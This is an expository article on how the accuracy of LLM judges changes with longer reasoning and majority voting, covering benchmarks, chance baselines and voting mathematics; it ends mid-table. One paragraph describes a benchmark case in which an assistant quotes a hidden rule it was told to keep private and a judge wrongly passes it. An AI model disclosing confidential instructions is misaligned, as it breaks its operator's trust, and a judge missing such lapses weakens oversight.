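# How the accuracy of AI judges changes with longer reasoning and repeated verdicts

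## The judge, the verdict and two ways to spend more compute

A large language model (LLM) generates text one fragment at a time. Developers mostly use LLMs to answer questions, write code or carry out tasks, but they also use them to assess the output of other models. A model in that role is called a judge, and each call to it ends in a verdict, which can be "correct" or "incorrect", a choice between answers A and B, or a score. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) named the practice "LLM-as-a-judge" and found that GPT-4's verdicts matched human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as one human matched another.

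Judges matter because other systems act on their verdicts. Leaderboards use them to rank models. Reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever earns a reward, can use them as the reward. In best-of-N selection, a model writes N answers to one question and a judge picks the one to keep. Better judging can help more than extra answers. *Scaling Evaluation-Time Compute with Reasoning Models as Evaluators* (Kim, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that, on a fixed compute budget, picking among 8 answers with a judge that reasons at length did 4.3 to 6.6% better than picking among 64 with evaluators that score directly.

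### One question, two answers

Take this question: find the integer n between 0 and 180 for which cos n° = cos 568°.

Answer A subtracts a full turn of 360° from 568° to get 208°, then uses the rule cos θ = cos(360° − θ) to get n = 152.

Answer B has four steps:

1. Cosine repeats every 360°.
2. So cos 568° = cos 208°.
3. Since cos θ = cos(180° − θ), cos 208° = cos(−28°).
4. Cosine is the same for an angle and its negative, so n = 28.

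Answer A is right. The cosines of 568° and 152° are both about −0.88, while the cosine of 28° is about +0.88. Answer B leaves out a minus sign in step 3, where the rule should be cos(180° − θ) = −cos θ. Its other steps are correct, which makes the error easy to miss. Answer B is condensed from a real solution by Qwen2-7B-Instruct, a small open model. *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) includes that solution among its test cases.

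### The forms of judging

In the simplest form, the judge scores one answer. It receives the question and answer B alone, and returns "incorrect" or a grade, say 3 out of 10. In the comparison form, the judge receives both answers and chooses between them, sometimes with the option of a tie. *From Generation to Judgment*, a survey of the field by Li, Jiang and colleagues (2024), represents both forms as R = J(C₁, …, Cₙ), where J is the judge, the Cs are the candidate answers and R is the result. Scoring has n = 1, comparison has n = 2, and a judge can also pick from a longer list.

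In their 2023 study of GPT-4 and other judges, Zheng and colleagues noted that the number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of models compared, while scoring answers one at a time may miss small differences between them. The order of the answers can also affect a pairwise verdict, since many judges tend to favour whichever answer comes first. A common remedy is to run the judge twice, with the order reversed the second time.

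A judge can also mark each step of a solution. On ProcessBench the verdict is the position of the earliest wrong step, or −1 if there is none. The benchmark counts steps from zero, so the correct verdict on answer B is 2. The test stops at the earliest error because later steps may follow validly from a wrong value, which makes them hard to label. Marking steps also catches solutions that reach the right result by bad reasoning. Expert annotators found a wrong step in 51.8% of solutions with correct final answers to problems from Omni-MATH, a collection of olympiad-level mathematics.

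The remaining form is the rubric, a list of concrete requirements that the judge checks one at a time. A rubric for the cosine question might include "reduces 568° to an angle within one turn", which both answers satisfy, and "uses only valid identities", which answer B fails. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) introduces RuVerBench, a set of 2,458 such checks on research reports and on the logs of coding agents, which average about 49,000 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). In one example, a user asks an assistant to paste a secret key. The assistant rightly refuses, but it quotes a hidden rule that it had been told not to mention. The rubric line is about quoting hidden instructions, but the judge passed the assistant because it had protected the key.

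### Reference labels and chance accuracy

Accuracy is the share of items on which the verdict matches the reference label, so it depends on where the labels come from. Some labels come from how the item was built. *RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) pairs correct code with a buggy version. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) adds a constraint such as "Answer without the letter u" to a question and runs a short program to check which answers comply.

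Expert labels take more work to collect. For ProcessBench, Zheng and colleagues had three annotators with doctoral-level knowledge of mathematics label each solution, and added up to two more if the three disagreed. They discarded about 30% of the solutions because no three annotators agreed. They warn that some of the remaining labels may be wrong and that the discarded solutions may have been the hardest. For RuVerBench, two groups labelled every item independently and agreed on 90.4% of them, then settled the rest.

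Models sometimes help to make the labels. For the factuality questions in RewardBench 2, two language models assess each answer separately, and the label is kept only if they agree. Malik and colleagues spot-checked the results, but a judge that makes the same mistakes as those two models would still be marked correct on those items. For older test sets labelled with human preferences, Lambert and colleagues put the ceiling on accuracy at 60 to 70%, because the people who labelled them disagreed so often.

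An accuracy figure also needs a floor for comparison, namely what blind guessing would score.

| Form of judging | Possible verdicts | Accuracy of a uniform random guess |
|---|---|---|
| Score one answer | correct, incorrect | 50% |
| Grade one answer | 1 to 10 | 10% for an exact match |
| Choose between two answers | A, B | 50% |
| Choose among four answers | one of four | 25% |
| Find the earliest wrong step | any step, or none | 20% for a four-step solution, less for longer ones |
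| Check one rubric line | yes, no | 50% |

Guessing uniformly is not the only blind strategy. If 80% of the answers in a test are correct, a judge that always returns "correct" scores 80%. Peng and colleagues therefore use balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on lines that the output satisfies and the accuracy on lines that it fails, which gives any constant judge 50%. ProcessBench uses a stricter measure, an F1 score. With a as the accuracy on flawed solutions and b as the accuracy on flawless ones,

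F1 = 2ab / (a + b).

A judge that never finds an error has a = 0 and b = 1, so its F1 is zero.

Some studies instead correct for chance with Cohen's kappa, which is (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ), where pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. When pₑ is one half, an accuracy of 85% becomes a kappa of 0.70. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges on MT-Bench, a set of human preferences between chat answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro matched the human label 84.9% of the time but had a kappa of 0.51. The 84.9% leaves out items that people called a tie, which may partly explain why the kappa was below 0.70.

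### The benchmarks that recur

RewardBench has just under 3,000 prompts, each with a better and a worse answer, covering chat, trick questions, safety, code and mathematics. Its makers designed it for reward models, which usually output a number rather than text, but researchers now use it to test language-model judges too. The best of the 21 judges in Norman and colleagues' study scored about 96% on it.

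RewardBench 2 has 1,865 prompts in six domains, and in most domains the judge must find the one right answer among four. Models score about 20 points lower on it than on RewardBench.

ProcessBench has 3,400 step-by-step solutions to mathematics problems, from grade-school exercises to olympiad questions, written by twelve different models.

### Why the same judge can answer differently twice

At each step, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. At 1 the software uses the probabilities unchanged, and at 0 it always picks the most likely token. Each token becomes part of the input for the next, so one different draw early on can change all the text after it.

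Many judges write reasoning before they give a verdict, and the tokens in that reasoning are called reasoning tokens. ProcessBench includes a trace from QwQ-32B-Preview, an open model trained to reason at length, on the solution behind answer B. The model confirms the first two steps. At the third, it questions the rule and goes through several true identities that do not show whether the rule holds. It then tries θ = 30°, finds that cos 150° is −√3/2 while cos 30° is √3/2, and marks the step as the earliest error. Another run of the same judge might not try that angle and might accept the step.

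A judge has some probability q of being right on a given item each time it is called. If A is the correct answer and 70 of 100 calls choose it over B, q is about 0.7 for that item. The accuracy of single calls on a benchmark is the average of q over its items. An average of 0.8 could come from a judge that is right 80% of the time on every item, or from one that is always right on 80% of the items and always wrong on the rest.

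Setting the temperature to 0 reduces the variation but does not remove it. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (Ayyagari, 2026) measured flip rates across ten identical re-runs at that setting, ranging from 0.13% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 5–10% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Ayyagari suspects rounding effects on shared servers, but the study did not isolate the cause.

Repeatability is how often a judge gives the same verdict again on the same item, and it differs from accuracy. A judge that always picked the first answer would be perfectly repeatable, but with the answers in random order it would be right half the time. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), LLaMA-3-8B was a more repeatable judge than Qwen2.5-7B, giving identical scores on repeated runs for 97.3% of answers compared with 92.3%, but its scores tracked human ratings less closely. In *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, Zhang,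 Gondara and Novikova (2026) tested models on answering finance questions rather than judging answers, and found that 60% of the wrong answers came from cases where the model answered almost the same way every time.

### Longer thinking and more verdicts

Judge compute is all the inference spent on judging one item, counted in tokens, calls, money or time. Holding the model fixed, there are two main ways to increase it. One is to raise the thinking length, the number of reasoning tokens before the verdict. The other is repeated sampling: ask the same question k times and combine the k verdicts by a fixed rule, such as a majority vote. (A judge can also split one judgment into smaller questions, as Kim and colleagues do when they check each step of a solution in a separate call.) If a call reads I tokens and writes T, the cost of judging one item is roughly

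cost = k × (I × input price + T × output price).

Doubling k doubles the total cost, while doubling the thinking length roughly doubles only the output cost. But longer thinking means a longer wait, whereas k calls can run in parallel.

A longer chain of reasoning can change q itself, because it gives the judge room for a check like the one at θ = 30°. In an early test, Zheng and colleagues gave GPT-4 ten mathematics questions, each with the answers in both orders. It accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 trials with the default prompt, and in 6 of 20 with a prompt that asked for reasoning first. Twenty trials of a 2023 model give only a rough estimate of the effect's size, but its direction is clear. Repeated sampling doesn't change q, but it makes the final verdict depend less on the luck of one draw. This helps on items where the judge is usually right and hurts on items where it is usually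 wrong.

A scaling curve shows the result of either method by plotting accuracy against judge compute, which usually doubles from one setting to the next. When the horizontal axis is the number of verdicts k, the plot is called a vote-accuracy curve. A typical curve rises and then flattens, and the headroom at any point is the accuracy still to be gained before the curve levels off. On ProcessBench, Kim and colleagues measured an F1 of 74.5 for QwQ-32B with one chain of reasoning and 76.8 with a majority vote over eight, a gain of 2.3 points for eight times the compute. The same vote raised the F1 of the model's earlier preview release from 50.9 to 71.5. A curve therefore describes one judge on one task, and even a closely related judge can have a very different curve.

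## How majority voting changes accuracy

The difference between one judge's curve and another's starts with what happens when a judge votes on a single item.

### Voting on one item

Suppose a question has two possible verdicts, one of them right. Each call to the judge is right with probability q, whatever the other calls return. After three calls, the majority is right in two cases. All three verdicts may be right, which has probability q³. Or exactly two may be right, and since the wrong verdict can come first, second or third, that has probability 3q²(1 − q). Together,

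P₃(q) = q³ + 3q²(1 − q) = 3q² − 2q³.

At q = 0.70 this is 0.343 + 0.441 = 0.784. For any odd number of verdicts k, the same counting gives

P_k(q) = the sum, for j from (k + 1)/2 to k, of C(k, j) × q^j × (1 − q)^(k − j).

Here j is the number of correct verdicts, and C(k, j) is the number of ways to choose j of the k verdicts. An odd k rules out ties. If a coin flip settles ties, an even k gives the same accuracy as k − 1, so four votes are exactly as accurate as three.

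| q | 1 vote | 3 votes | 5 votes | 7 votes | 9 votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.900 | 0.972 | 0.991 | 0.997 | 0.999 |
| 0.70 | 0.700 | 0.784 | 0.837 | 0.874 | 0.901 |
| 0.51 | 0.510 | 0.515 | 0.519 | 0.522 | 0.525 |
| 0.40 | 0.400 | 0.352 | 0.317 | 0.290 | 0.267 |
| 0.10 | 0.100 | 0.028 | 0.009 | 0.003 | 0.001 |

Accuracy rises when q is above one half and falls when it is below. To see why, add two more verdicts to a vote of k. They can change the result only if the first k verdicts were split by a single vote. If the right side was one vote behind, two right verdicts rescue it. If it was one vote ahead, two wrong verdicts sink it. Subtracting the second probability from the first gives

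P_(k+2)(q) − P_k(q) = C(k, (k + 1)/2) × [q(1 − q)]^((k + 1)/2) × (2q − 1).

Because of the factor 2q − 1, extra votes raise accuracy when q is above one half, lower it when q is below one half, and leave it unchanged at exactly one half. The factor q(1 − q) determines how long accuracy keeps changing as votes are added. It is largest at one half, so accuracy changes slowly over many votes when q is near one half and settles quickly when q is far from it. An item at 0.90 has almost nothing left to gain after five votes, while an item at 0.51 reaches only about 0.58 after 101 votes. Wherever voting changes accuracy, each further pair of votes changes it by less than the pair before.

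### Condorcet's jury theorem and self-consistency

In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet studied groups that choose between two options by majority. His theorem, as stated in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021), assumes that voters are right or wrong independently of each other and that each is right with the same probability above one half. Under these assumptions, a larger group is more likely to be right, and that probability approaches 1 as the group grows. Pierre-Simon Laplace gave the first formal proof in 1812.

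The second conclusion is hard to believe. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012), in *Epistemic Democracy with Defensible Premises*, calculate that if 100,000 voters are each right 51% of the time, the majority would be right with probability 0.99999999987. They attribute this implausible result to the premise that votes are independent. In their example, a government asks its economic advisers in late 2007 whether a recession is coming. The advisers never speak to each other, but they read the same figures, so if the figures mislead one adviser, they probably mislead the rest. The advisers' votes are independent only when shared causes, such as these figures, are held fixed.

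When one judge is called repeatedly, the item, prompt and model affect every verdict. Once these are fixed, only the random draw of tokens varies between calls, so it is reasonable to assume that the verdicts on any one item are independent. However, q then varies between items and may be below one half on some of them. The encyclopedia entry describes a version of the theorem that allows for this. If, for every margin, q is above one half by that margin at least as often as it is below by the same margin, larger groups still do better, but their accuracy levels off below 1 if q is below one half on any items.

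Language-model researchers first used majority voting mainly to answer questions. In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) sampled several chains of reasoning for each question and kept the most frequent final answer. This beat the usual method, a single chain built from the most likely tokens, on all four models and every task they tried. Voting needs no extra training or labels, so developers can apply it to a judge without changes.

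### Three judges with the same accuracy

A judge's average accuracy does not determine what voting will do for it. Take three judges that are each right 70% of the time on a single call:

- The uniform judge has q = 0.70 on every item.
- The fixed judge is always right on 70% of items and always wrong on the other 30%.
- The mixed judge has q = 0.85 on 80% of items and q = 0.10 on the other 20%.

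A majority vote's accuracy on the whole test is the average of P_k(q) over the items. For the mixed judge with three votes, this average is 0.8 × 0.939 + 0.2 × 0.028 = 0.757.

| Judge | 1 vote | 3 votes | 5 votes | 9 votes | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.700 | 0.784 | 0.837 | 0.901 | 1.000 |
| Fixed | 0.700 | 0.700 | 0.700 | 0.700 | 0.700 |
| Mixed | 0.700 | 0.757 | 0.780 | 0.796 | 0.800 |

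The uniform judge meets the premises of Condorcet's jury theorem, so its accuracy approaches 100% as votes are added. The fixed judge gives the same verdict on an item every time, so voting doesn't change its accuracy. The mixed judge gains 12 points on the items it usually gets right and loses 2 on the items it usually gets wrong, so its accuracy levels off 10 points above that of a single verdict.

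As the number of votes grows, majority-vote accuracy approaches the share of items with q above one half, plus half the share with q exactly one half, where q is the probability that a single verdict on an item is correct. How far q is from one half affects only how many votes it takes to get close to that limit.

### Curves that change direction

All three curves above are flat or rising, but a vote-accuracy curve can also fall or change direction partway. In *When Can Voting Help, Hurt, or Change Course?*, Liu (2026) constructs five judges that are each right 75% of the time on a single call but whose curves have five different shapes.

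One example is a judge whose probability q of giving a correct vote is 0.90 on 70% of items and 0.40 on the other 30%. Its accuracy rises from 0.750 with one vote to 0.786 with three and 0.789 with five, then drops to 0.785 with seven and keeps falling towards 0.70. After five votes, the majority is almost always correct on the items with q = 0.90, so more votes add little there. Accuracy on the items with q = 0.40 keeps falling for much longer because 0.40 is close to one half.

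Another judge's accuracy dips from 0.750 to about 0.738 at five votes and later climbs to 0.792. A third judge is right with probability q = 0.51 on slightly more than half its items and always right on the rest. Its accuracy approaches 1 as votes are added, but three votes bring it to only 0.753. Someone who tried three votes on that judge would conclude that voting was useless, which is true at any practical number of votes.

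Turns like these also show up in practice. Chen, Davis and colleagues (2024), in *Are More LM Calls All You Need?*, asked GPT-3.5 multiple-choice questions in high-school physics and found that majority voting first raised accuracy and then lowered it. They traced the pattern to a mixture of easy questions, where more calls help, and hard ones, where more calls hurt. For a test with two kinds of question and two possible answers, they also give a formula for the best number of calls. Let a share α of the questions have q = p₁, above one half, and let the rest have q = p₂, below one half. Then the peak is near

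k* = 2 × ln[α(2p₁ − 1) / ((1 − α)(1 − 2p₂))] / ln[p₂(1 − p₂) / (p₁(1 − p₁))].

For the judge with items at 0.90 and 0.40, this formula puts the peak at 4.6 votes, and the actual peak is at five. The formula applies when the hard questions are closer to one half than the easy ones and the first extra votes help. The general conditions that Chen and colleagues give for rising and falling curves are less reliable. They imply that the mixed judge loses accuracy at first, but direct calculation shows that it gains accuracy with every added pair of votes. The increment formula gives the right direction in each case, because the change in accuracy from k to k + 2 votes is the average of that formula over the items.

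### Bounding the curve from two calls per item

Nobody knows q for each item in advance, and estimating it well would take many calls. *Two Calls, Two Moments, and the Vote-Accuracy Curve of Repeated LLM Inference* (Liu, 2026) shows how much can be learned by running the judge twice on every item in a labelled set and counting how often both verdicts are right, both are wrong, or only one is right.

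Two numbers come out of this count. The first, μ, is single-call accuracy, the average of q. The second, ν, is the share of items with both verdicts right. Since two independent calls on an item are both right with probability q², ν is the average of q². From these,

ρ = (ν − μ²) / (μ(1 − μ)),

which is the correlation between being right on one call and being right on another call for the same item. It is 0 if q is the same everywhere and 1 if the judge always repeats itself. The rate at which two calls disagree is 2(μ − ν).

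The three-vote accuracy averages 3q² − 2q³ over the items, so it equals 3ν minus twice the average of q³. Two calls give ν but leave the average of q³ unknown. It can only vary so much, though. For any number a, q(q − a)² is never negative, and averaging it over items with a = ν/μ shows that the average of q³ is at least ν²/μ. A similar step, with (1 − q)(q − b)² and b = (μ − ν)/(1 − μ), gives a maximum. The result is

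lowest three-vote accuracy = ν + 2(μ − ν)² / (1 − μ)

highest three-vote accuracy = 3ν − 2ν² / μ.

Each bound is reached by some judge with the same μ and ν. The gap between the bounds is 2μ(1 − μ)ρ(1 − ρ), which is at most 12.5 percentage points.

| Judge | Both right (ν) | Verdicts differ | Both wrong | ρ | Three-vote bounds | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.09 | 0 | 0.784 to 0.784 | 0.784 |
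| Fixed | 0.70 | 0 | 0.30 | 1 | 0.700 to 0.700 | 0.700 |
| Mixed | 0.58 | 0.24 | 0.18 | 0.43 | 0.676 to 0.779 | 0.757 |

Two calls per item determine the three-vote accuracy of the uniform and fixed judges exactly, but they don't show whether voting helps the mixed judge. The mixed judge's lower bound of 0.676 is the three-vote accuracy of a second judge that is always right on half the items and has q = 0.40 on the other half. Both judges have μ = 0.70 and ν = 0.58, so two calls per item can't distinguish them, however many items are labelled. Voting lowers the second judge's accuracy from 0.70 to 0.676 with three votes and 0.659 with five, and its accuracy approaches 0.50 as more votes are added.

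Three votes are guaranteed to beat one call, for every judge with the observed μ and ν, exactly when μ is above one half and

ρ < 1 − 1/(2μ).

In terms of counts, a judge passes the test if items where its two verdicts differ are more than twice as common as items where both are wrong. The mixed judge fails, because its ρ is 0.43 and the limit is 0.29. Out of 100 items, its verdicts differ on 24 and are both wrong on 18, so passing would take more than 36 items with differing verdicts. A judge that fails the test can still gain from voting, as the mixed judge does, but two calls per item aren't enough to establish the gain.

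The same μ and ν also bound accuracy at any larger number of votes. There is no simple formula for five votes or more, but the highest and lowest accuracy always come from judges with at most three different values of q, which makes them easy for a computer to find. A formula does exist for the limit of the curve. When μ is above one half, the highest possible limit is 3μ − 2ν, or 1 if that is smaller. The lowest is 2ν − μ, provided that more than half of the wrong verdicts come from items where both calls are wrong. (Otherwise it is (μ − ½)² / ((μ − ½)² + ν − μ²).)

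For the mixed judge, those formulas put the limit anywhere between 0.46 and 0.94. Two almost identical judges can have limits at opposite ends of this range. Both are always right on 46% of items and always wrong on 6%. On the remaining 48%, one has q just above one half and the other has q just below it. Their accuracies are practically indistinguishable with a handful of votes, but differ by 48 percentage points with unlimited votes. Two calls are therefore useful for estimating accuracy with three or five votes, but give very little information about the limit.

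### Tests on QNLI and QQP

Liu tried the method on two sets of yes-or-no judgments. QNLI asks whether a sentence contains the answer to a question, and QQP asks whether two questions are duplicates. Three small open models, Llama 3.1-8B, Phi-4-mini and Qwen2.5-7B, each answered 8,192 items per task, five times per item at each temperature (0.2, 1.0 and 2.0). The table shows seven of the 18 combinations of task, model and temperature, with μ and ρ calculated from the first two calls and the gains from all five.

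| Task | Model | Temperature | Accuracy, one call (%) | ρ | Gain, 3 votes (points) | Gain, 5 votes (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QNLI | Llama 3.1-8B | 0.2 | 80.7 | 0.88 | +0.11 | +0.08 |
| QNLI | Llama 3.1-8B | 2.0 | 75.5 | 0.42 | +1.62 | +2.47 |
| QNLI | Phi-4-mini | 2.0 | 80.2 | 0.52 | +1.34 | +1.98 |
| QNLI | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.2 | 84.2 | 0.98 | +0.01 | −0.03 |
| QQP | Llama 3.1-8B | 0.2 | 65.3 | 0.87 | −0.04 | −0.06 |
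| QQP | Llama 3.1-8B | 1.0 | 62.2 | 0.43 | +1.47 | +1.92 |
| QQP | Llama 3.1-8B | 2.0 | 60.2 | 0.23 | +1.73 | +2.57 |

The gains from voting are small throughout, and they correlate much more strongly with ρ than with accuracy. Raising Llama's temperature on QQP made single calls less accurate and increased the gain from voting, but not by enough to make up the difference. Five votes at temperature 2.0 were right about 63% of the time, while one call at 0.2 was right about 65%. None of the 18 settings passes the test for a guaranteed gain, although voting improved accuracy in most of them.

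Comparing two calls per item was better for ruling out gains from voting. Qwen at temperature 0.2 gave different verdicts on only 51 of the 8,192 QNLI items. Three votes can change accuracy by at most half the rate at which two calls disagree. After allowing for sampling error and for the choice among 18 settings, Liu puts the possible gain at no more than 0.46 points for three votes and 0.47 for five. When a model repeats its verdicts this consistently, there is little reason to pay for a second call.

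To see whether the method could also confirm a gain, Liu designed two more settings on development data and tested each on 6,144 fresh draws. One gave Llama long QQP pairs at temperature 2.0, and the other gave Phi QNLI items at the same temperature, with the question's wording chosen at random for each call. For the long QQP pairs, the two verdicts differed on 2,310 items and were both wrong on 966, which passes the two-to-one test. With 95% joint confidence, the gain from three votes was at least 0.70 points for Llama and 0.72 for Phi. When Liu added a third call on 1,024 of the items in each setting, the observed gains were 3.2 and 4.7 points. This check reuses the first two calls, so it is not a fully independent test of the bounds.

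The Phi result also shows how a gain from voting can be misleading. With random wordings, Phi's accuracy rose from 76.5% on one call to 81.2% with three votes, but one call with a direct wording was right on 84.3% of the same items. The random wordings lowered accuracy and created much of the disagreement that voting then removed, and voting recovered only part of the lost accuracy.

A ranking by single calls can reverse after voting. On QNLI, Phi at temperature 2.0 trailed Llama at 0.2 by 0.86 points with one call, but led by 0.37 with three votes and by 1.04 with five. Llama's verdicts were repeated too often for voting to help, with ρ at 0.88, compared with 0.52 for Phi. Anyone planning to use five votes should therefore compare judges at five votes. The reversal wouldn't have changed the best choice here, because a single call to Qwen was right more often than five votes from either Phi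 or Llama.

To get a single forecast instead of a range, Liu assumes that item difficulty follows a bell curve and finds the curve that matches μ and ν. Across the 18 settings, this model's forecasts were off by about 0.2 points on average at both three and five votes, compared with about 0.35 for the midpoint of the bounds. The next table shows the model's forecasts for judges that are right 70% of the time.

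| ρ | 3 votes (%) | 5 votes (%) | Limit (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 77.2 | 81.3 | 96.3 |
| 0.20 | 74.6 | 76.6 | 82.0 |
| 0.50 | 71.6 | 72.1 | 73.1 |
| 0.80 | 70.2 | 70.3 | 70.4 |

The mixed judge has a ρ of 0.43 and reaches 75.7% accuracy with three votes, well above the model's prediction. Its items fall into two separate groups, not the smooth bell curve of difficulty that the model assumes. The forecast depends on that assumption, but the bounds hold without it.

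Small test sets make it hard to tell whether voting helps. On 496 grade-school mathematics problems, Qwen3-14B had both answers right on 441, both wrong on 32 and one right on 23. Observed accuracy rose from 91.9% with one call to 92.7% with nine, but the 95% range for nine votes was 85.3% to 96.6%, so voting may not have helped.

### When the assumptions fail

The analysis above assumes that calls on the same item are independent once the item, the model and the prompt are fixed. Ordinary sampling comes close to meeting this assumption. The prompt's wording can also be chosen at random if each call draws its own, since q is then the average over the wordings. The assumption fails if the serving software reuses an earlier answer, if the random draws behind different calls are correlated, or if one call's input includes another call's verdict.

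Liu tested the first of these failures on 128 of the mathematics problems by storing each of three fresh answers and returning it three times. The first two calls then always agreed, so ρ was exactly 1 and the bounds shrank to a single value, implying that more votes could not change the accuracy. The real accuracy with more votes differed from that value by up to 0.78 points, which was a small error but fell outside the bounds. Developers who measure repeatability should therefore check that repeated calls produce fresh answers. Votes from different judges raise a separate problem, since each judge has its own q and their mistakes may overlap.

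The other assumption is that there are only two possible verdicts, so all wrong votes agree. With three or more options, the most frequent answer wins even without a majority, and the result depends on how the wrong votes are spread. Suppose a judge picks the right one of three answers with probability 0.40. If all its mistakes go to one wrong answer, that answer has probability 0.60, and three votes reduce accuracy to 0.352. If the mistakes split evenly, each wrong answer has probability 0.30, and three votes raise accuracy to 0.424, with ties broken at random. As votes accumulate, accuracy goes to 0 in the first case and to 1 in the second. In *When Can Voting Help, Hurt, or Change Course?*, Liu proves that with three or more options, the probability q that a single vote is right never determines by itself how accuracy changes with the number of votes. So on the four-answer items of RewardBench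 2, voting can help even where the judge is wrong more often than right.

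## What repeated voting has gained in experiments

Results from experiments on repeated judging range from a gain of more than 20 points to a small loss. Some experiments measure how well a judge's verdicts agree with reference labels, and others measure only how well they agree with the same judge's other verdicts.

### How many votes it takes to settle

Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, asked two small OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, to compare two answers to each of 29 questions. Each judge compared each pair 50 times, at temperature 1 and with the answers in random order, and could choose either answer or a tie. Yagubyan picked answers of similar quality, and the judges' scores for the two sides averaged 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10. This makes it harder for a judge to be consistent than if one answer were clearly better.

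A question's flip rate is the share of its 50 verdicts that differ from the most common one. The average was 13.3% for GPT-4o-mini and 13.9% for GPT-4.1-mini, but the medians were only 4% and 6% because a minority of questions produced most of the flips. Each judge had eight questions with a flip rate above 20%. On one reasoning question, GPT-4.1-mini's flip rate was 56%, so its most common verdict received 44% of the votes. A flip rate above 50% is possible only because a tie is allowed as a third verdict.

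To find out how many votes are enough, Yagubyan drew k of the 50 verdicts at random, took their majority, and checked whether it matched the majority of all 50. The simulation repeated this 500 times for each k.

| Questions | Agreement with one verdict | Verdicts needed for 90% | Verdicts needed for 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 29 | 86.6% | about 3 | 11 |
| 14 with flip rates under 10% | about 97% | 1 | 3 |
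| 15 with flip rates of 10% or more | about 76% | 15 | more than 50 |

The one-verdict column equals 100% minus the average flip rate, apart from simulation error. The last entry makes sense only if the simulation could draw the same verdict more than once, since otherwise a draw of all 50 verdicts would always match their majority.

Nobody labelled the right answer to any of these questions. The 95% at 11 votes is agreement with the judge's own consensus, and if that consensus is wrong, 11 votes will reproduce the error more reliably than one. Yagubyan estimates in the discussion that a 100-question benchmark judged once contains 13.6 "incorrect" outcomes, but these only differ from the consensus, and some of them may be right.

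Other results in the same study imply that the consensus is sometimes wrong. The two judges' 50-vote majorities matched on only 22 of the 29 questions. If each question has one right verdict, at least one judge's majority is wrong on each of the other seven, so the majorities can be right at most 88% of the time on average. Rewording the prompt without changing its meaning also changed the majority verdict in 5 of 20 cases, though a few of these changes may be due to chance because each majority rested on only 20 verdicts. Collecting more votes with one wording would not reveal either problem.

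### Repeatable verdicts that are wrong

A study with reference labels can directly measure the gap between repeatability and accuracy. *Same Scores, Different Decisions* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used ContractNLI, a set of contracts in which annotators marked whether the contract supports a given statement, contradicts it or does not mention it. The models judge statements about contracts rather than other models' answers, but the task resembles checking a rubric line, with a third possible verdict.

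The researchers took one statement from each of 93 contracts and asked each of four models about it twelve times, three times in each of four request formats. The formats differed in which other statements the model could see and how many labels it had to return. Jev is a system built to choose between fixed options, and the other three are general language models.

| Model | Same answer all 12 times | Accuracy when all 12 agree | Accuracy over all calls |
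|---|---|---|---|
| Jev 1.13 | 84 of 93 | 79.8% | 75.3% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 77 of 93 | 85.7% | 80.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 76 of 93 | 92.1% | 84.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 72 of 93 | 88.9% | 80.0% |

Jev was the most repeatable of the four models and the least accurate. It gave the same wrong answer all twelve times on 17 contracts, compared with 6 for Claude Sonnet 5. Every model was right more often when its answers were unanimous than it was on average. But about a fifth of Jev's unanimous answers were wrong, so twelve matching answers did not guarantee a correct one.

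### Three votes on contracts

Zhang and colleagues then used recorded answers to calculate how voting would have affected accuracy. For 30 other contracts, they had also sent each model the identical request twelve times. They averaged the result over all 220 ways to choose three of the twelve answers, so that it didn't depend on one lucky draw. A label needed two of the three votes to win, and three different labels counted as a wrong answer. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, from one vote to three.

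| Model | Identical requests, 30 contracts | Three different formats, same 30 contracts | Three different formats, other 93 contracts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev 1.13 | −0.40 | +0.83 | −1.02 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.00 | +1.11 | +0.36 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | +0.09 | +0.19 | −0.65 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | +0.41 | +0.59 | −0.63 |

The 95% range of every entry includes zero. Sending five identical requests did no better, with changes between −0.56 and +0.68 points. Three votes cost three times as much as one. For GPT-5.6 Terra, the cost per decision rose from $0.0029 to $0.0086.

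When models received the same request repeatedly, they mostly gave the same answer, so voting could change little. Gemini 3.5 Flash gave the same label twelve times on all 30 contracts, and Jev and Claude Sonnet 5 did so on 29. Voting could have changed the accuracy of Jev or Claude Sonnet 5 by at most 3.3 points, because only one contract's label varied for each. GPT-5.6 Terra varied on six contracts, but its three-vote majority changed 2.04% of single answers from wrong to right and 1.95% from right to wrong, so the two effects almost cancelled.

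A sample of 30 contracts could easily miss a real gain of about one point. In the more informative 93-contract sample, the most favourable range, for Gemini 3.5 Flash, has an upper limit of 1.88 points, so a gain much above two points is unlikely for these models on this task. Persistent errors are a large part of the reason. Contracts on which the model gave the same wrong answer all twelve times accounted for 74% of Jev's errors and 42% of Claude Sonnet 5's, and voting over those answers cannot correct them.

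### Rubric checks that rise and then fall

Peng and colleagues measured the effect of more votes on a fixed fifth of RuVerBench, roughly 320 checks on research reports and 170 on the logs of coding agents. Six judges each checked every rubric line nine times at temperature 1. Voting made little difference on the research reports, where the score moved by between −0.2 and +1.2 points across all six judges and every number of votes. The changes were larger on the coding logs, which are about seven times as long. The table lists these changes in points of balanced accuracy, relative to one vote.

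| Judge | 3 votes | 5 votes | 7 votes | 9 votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
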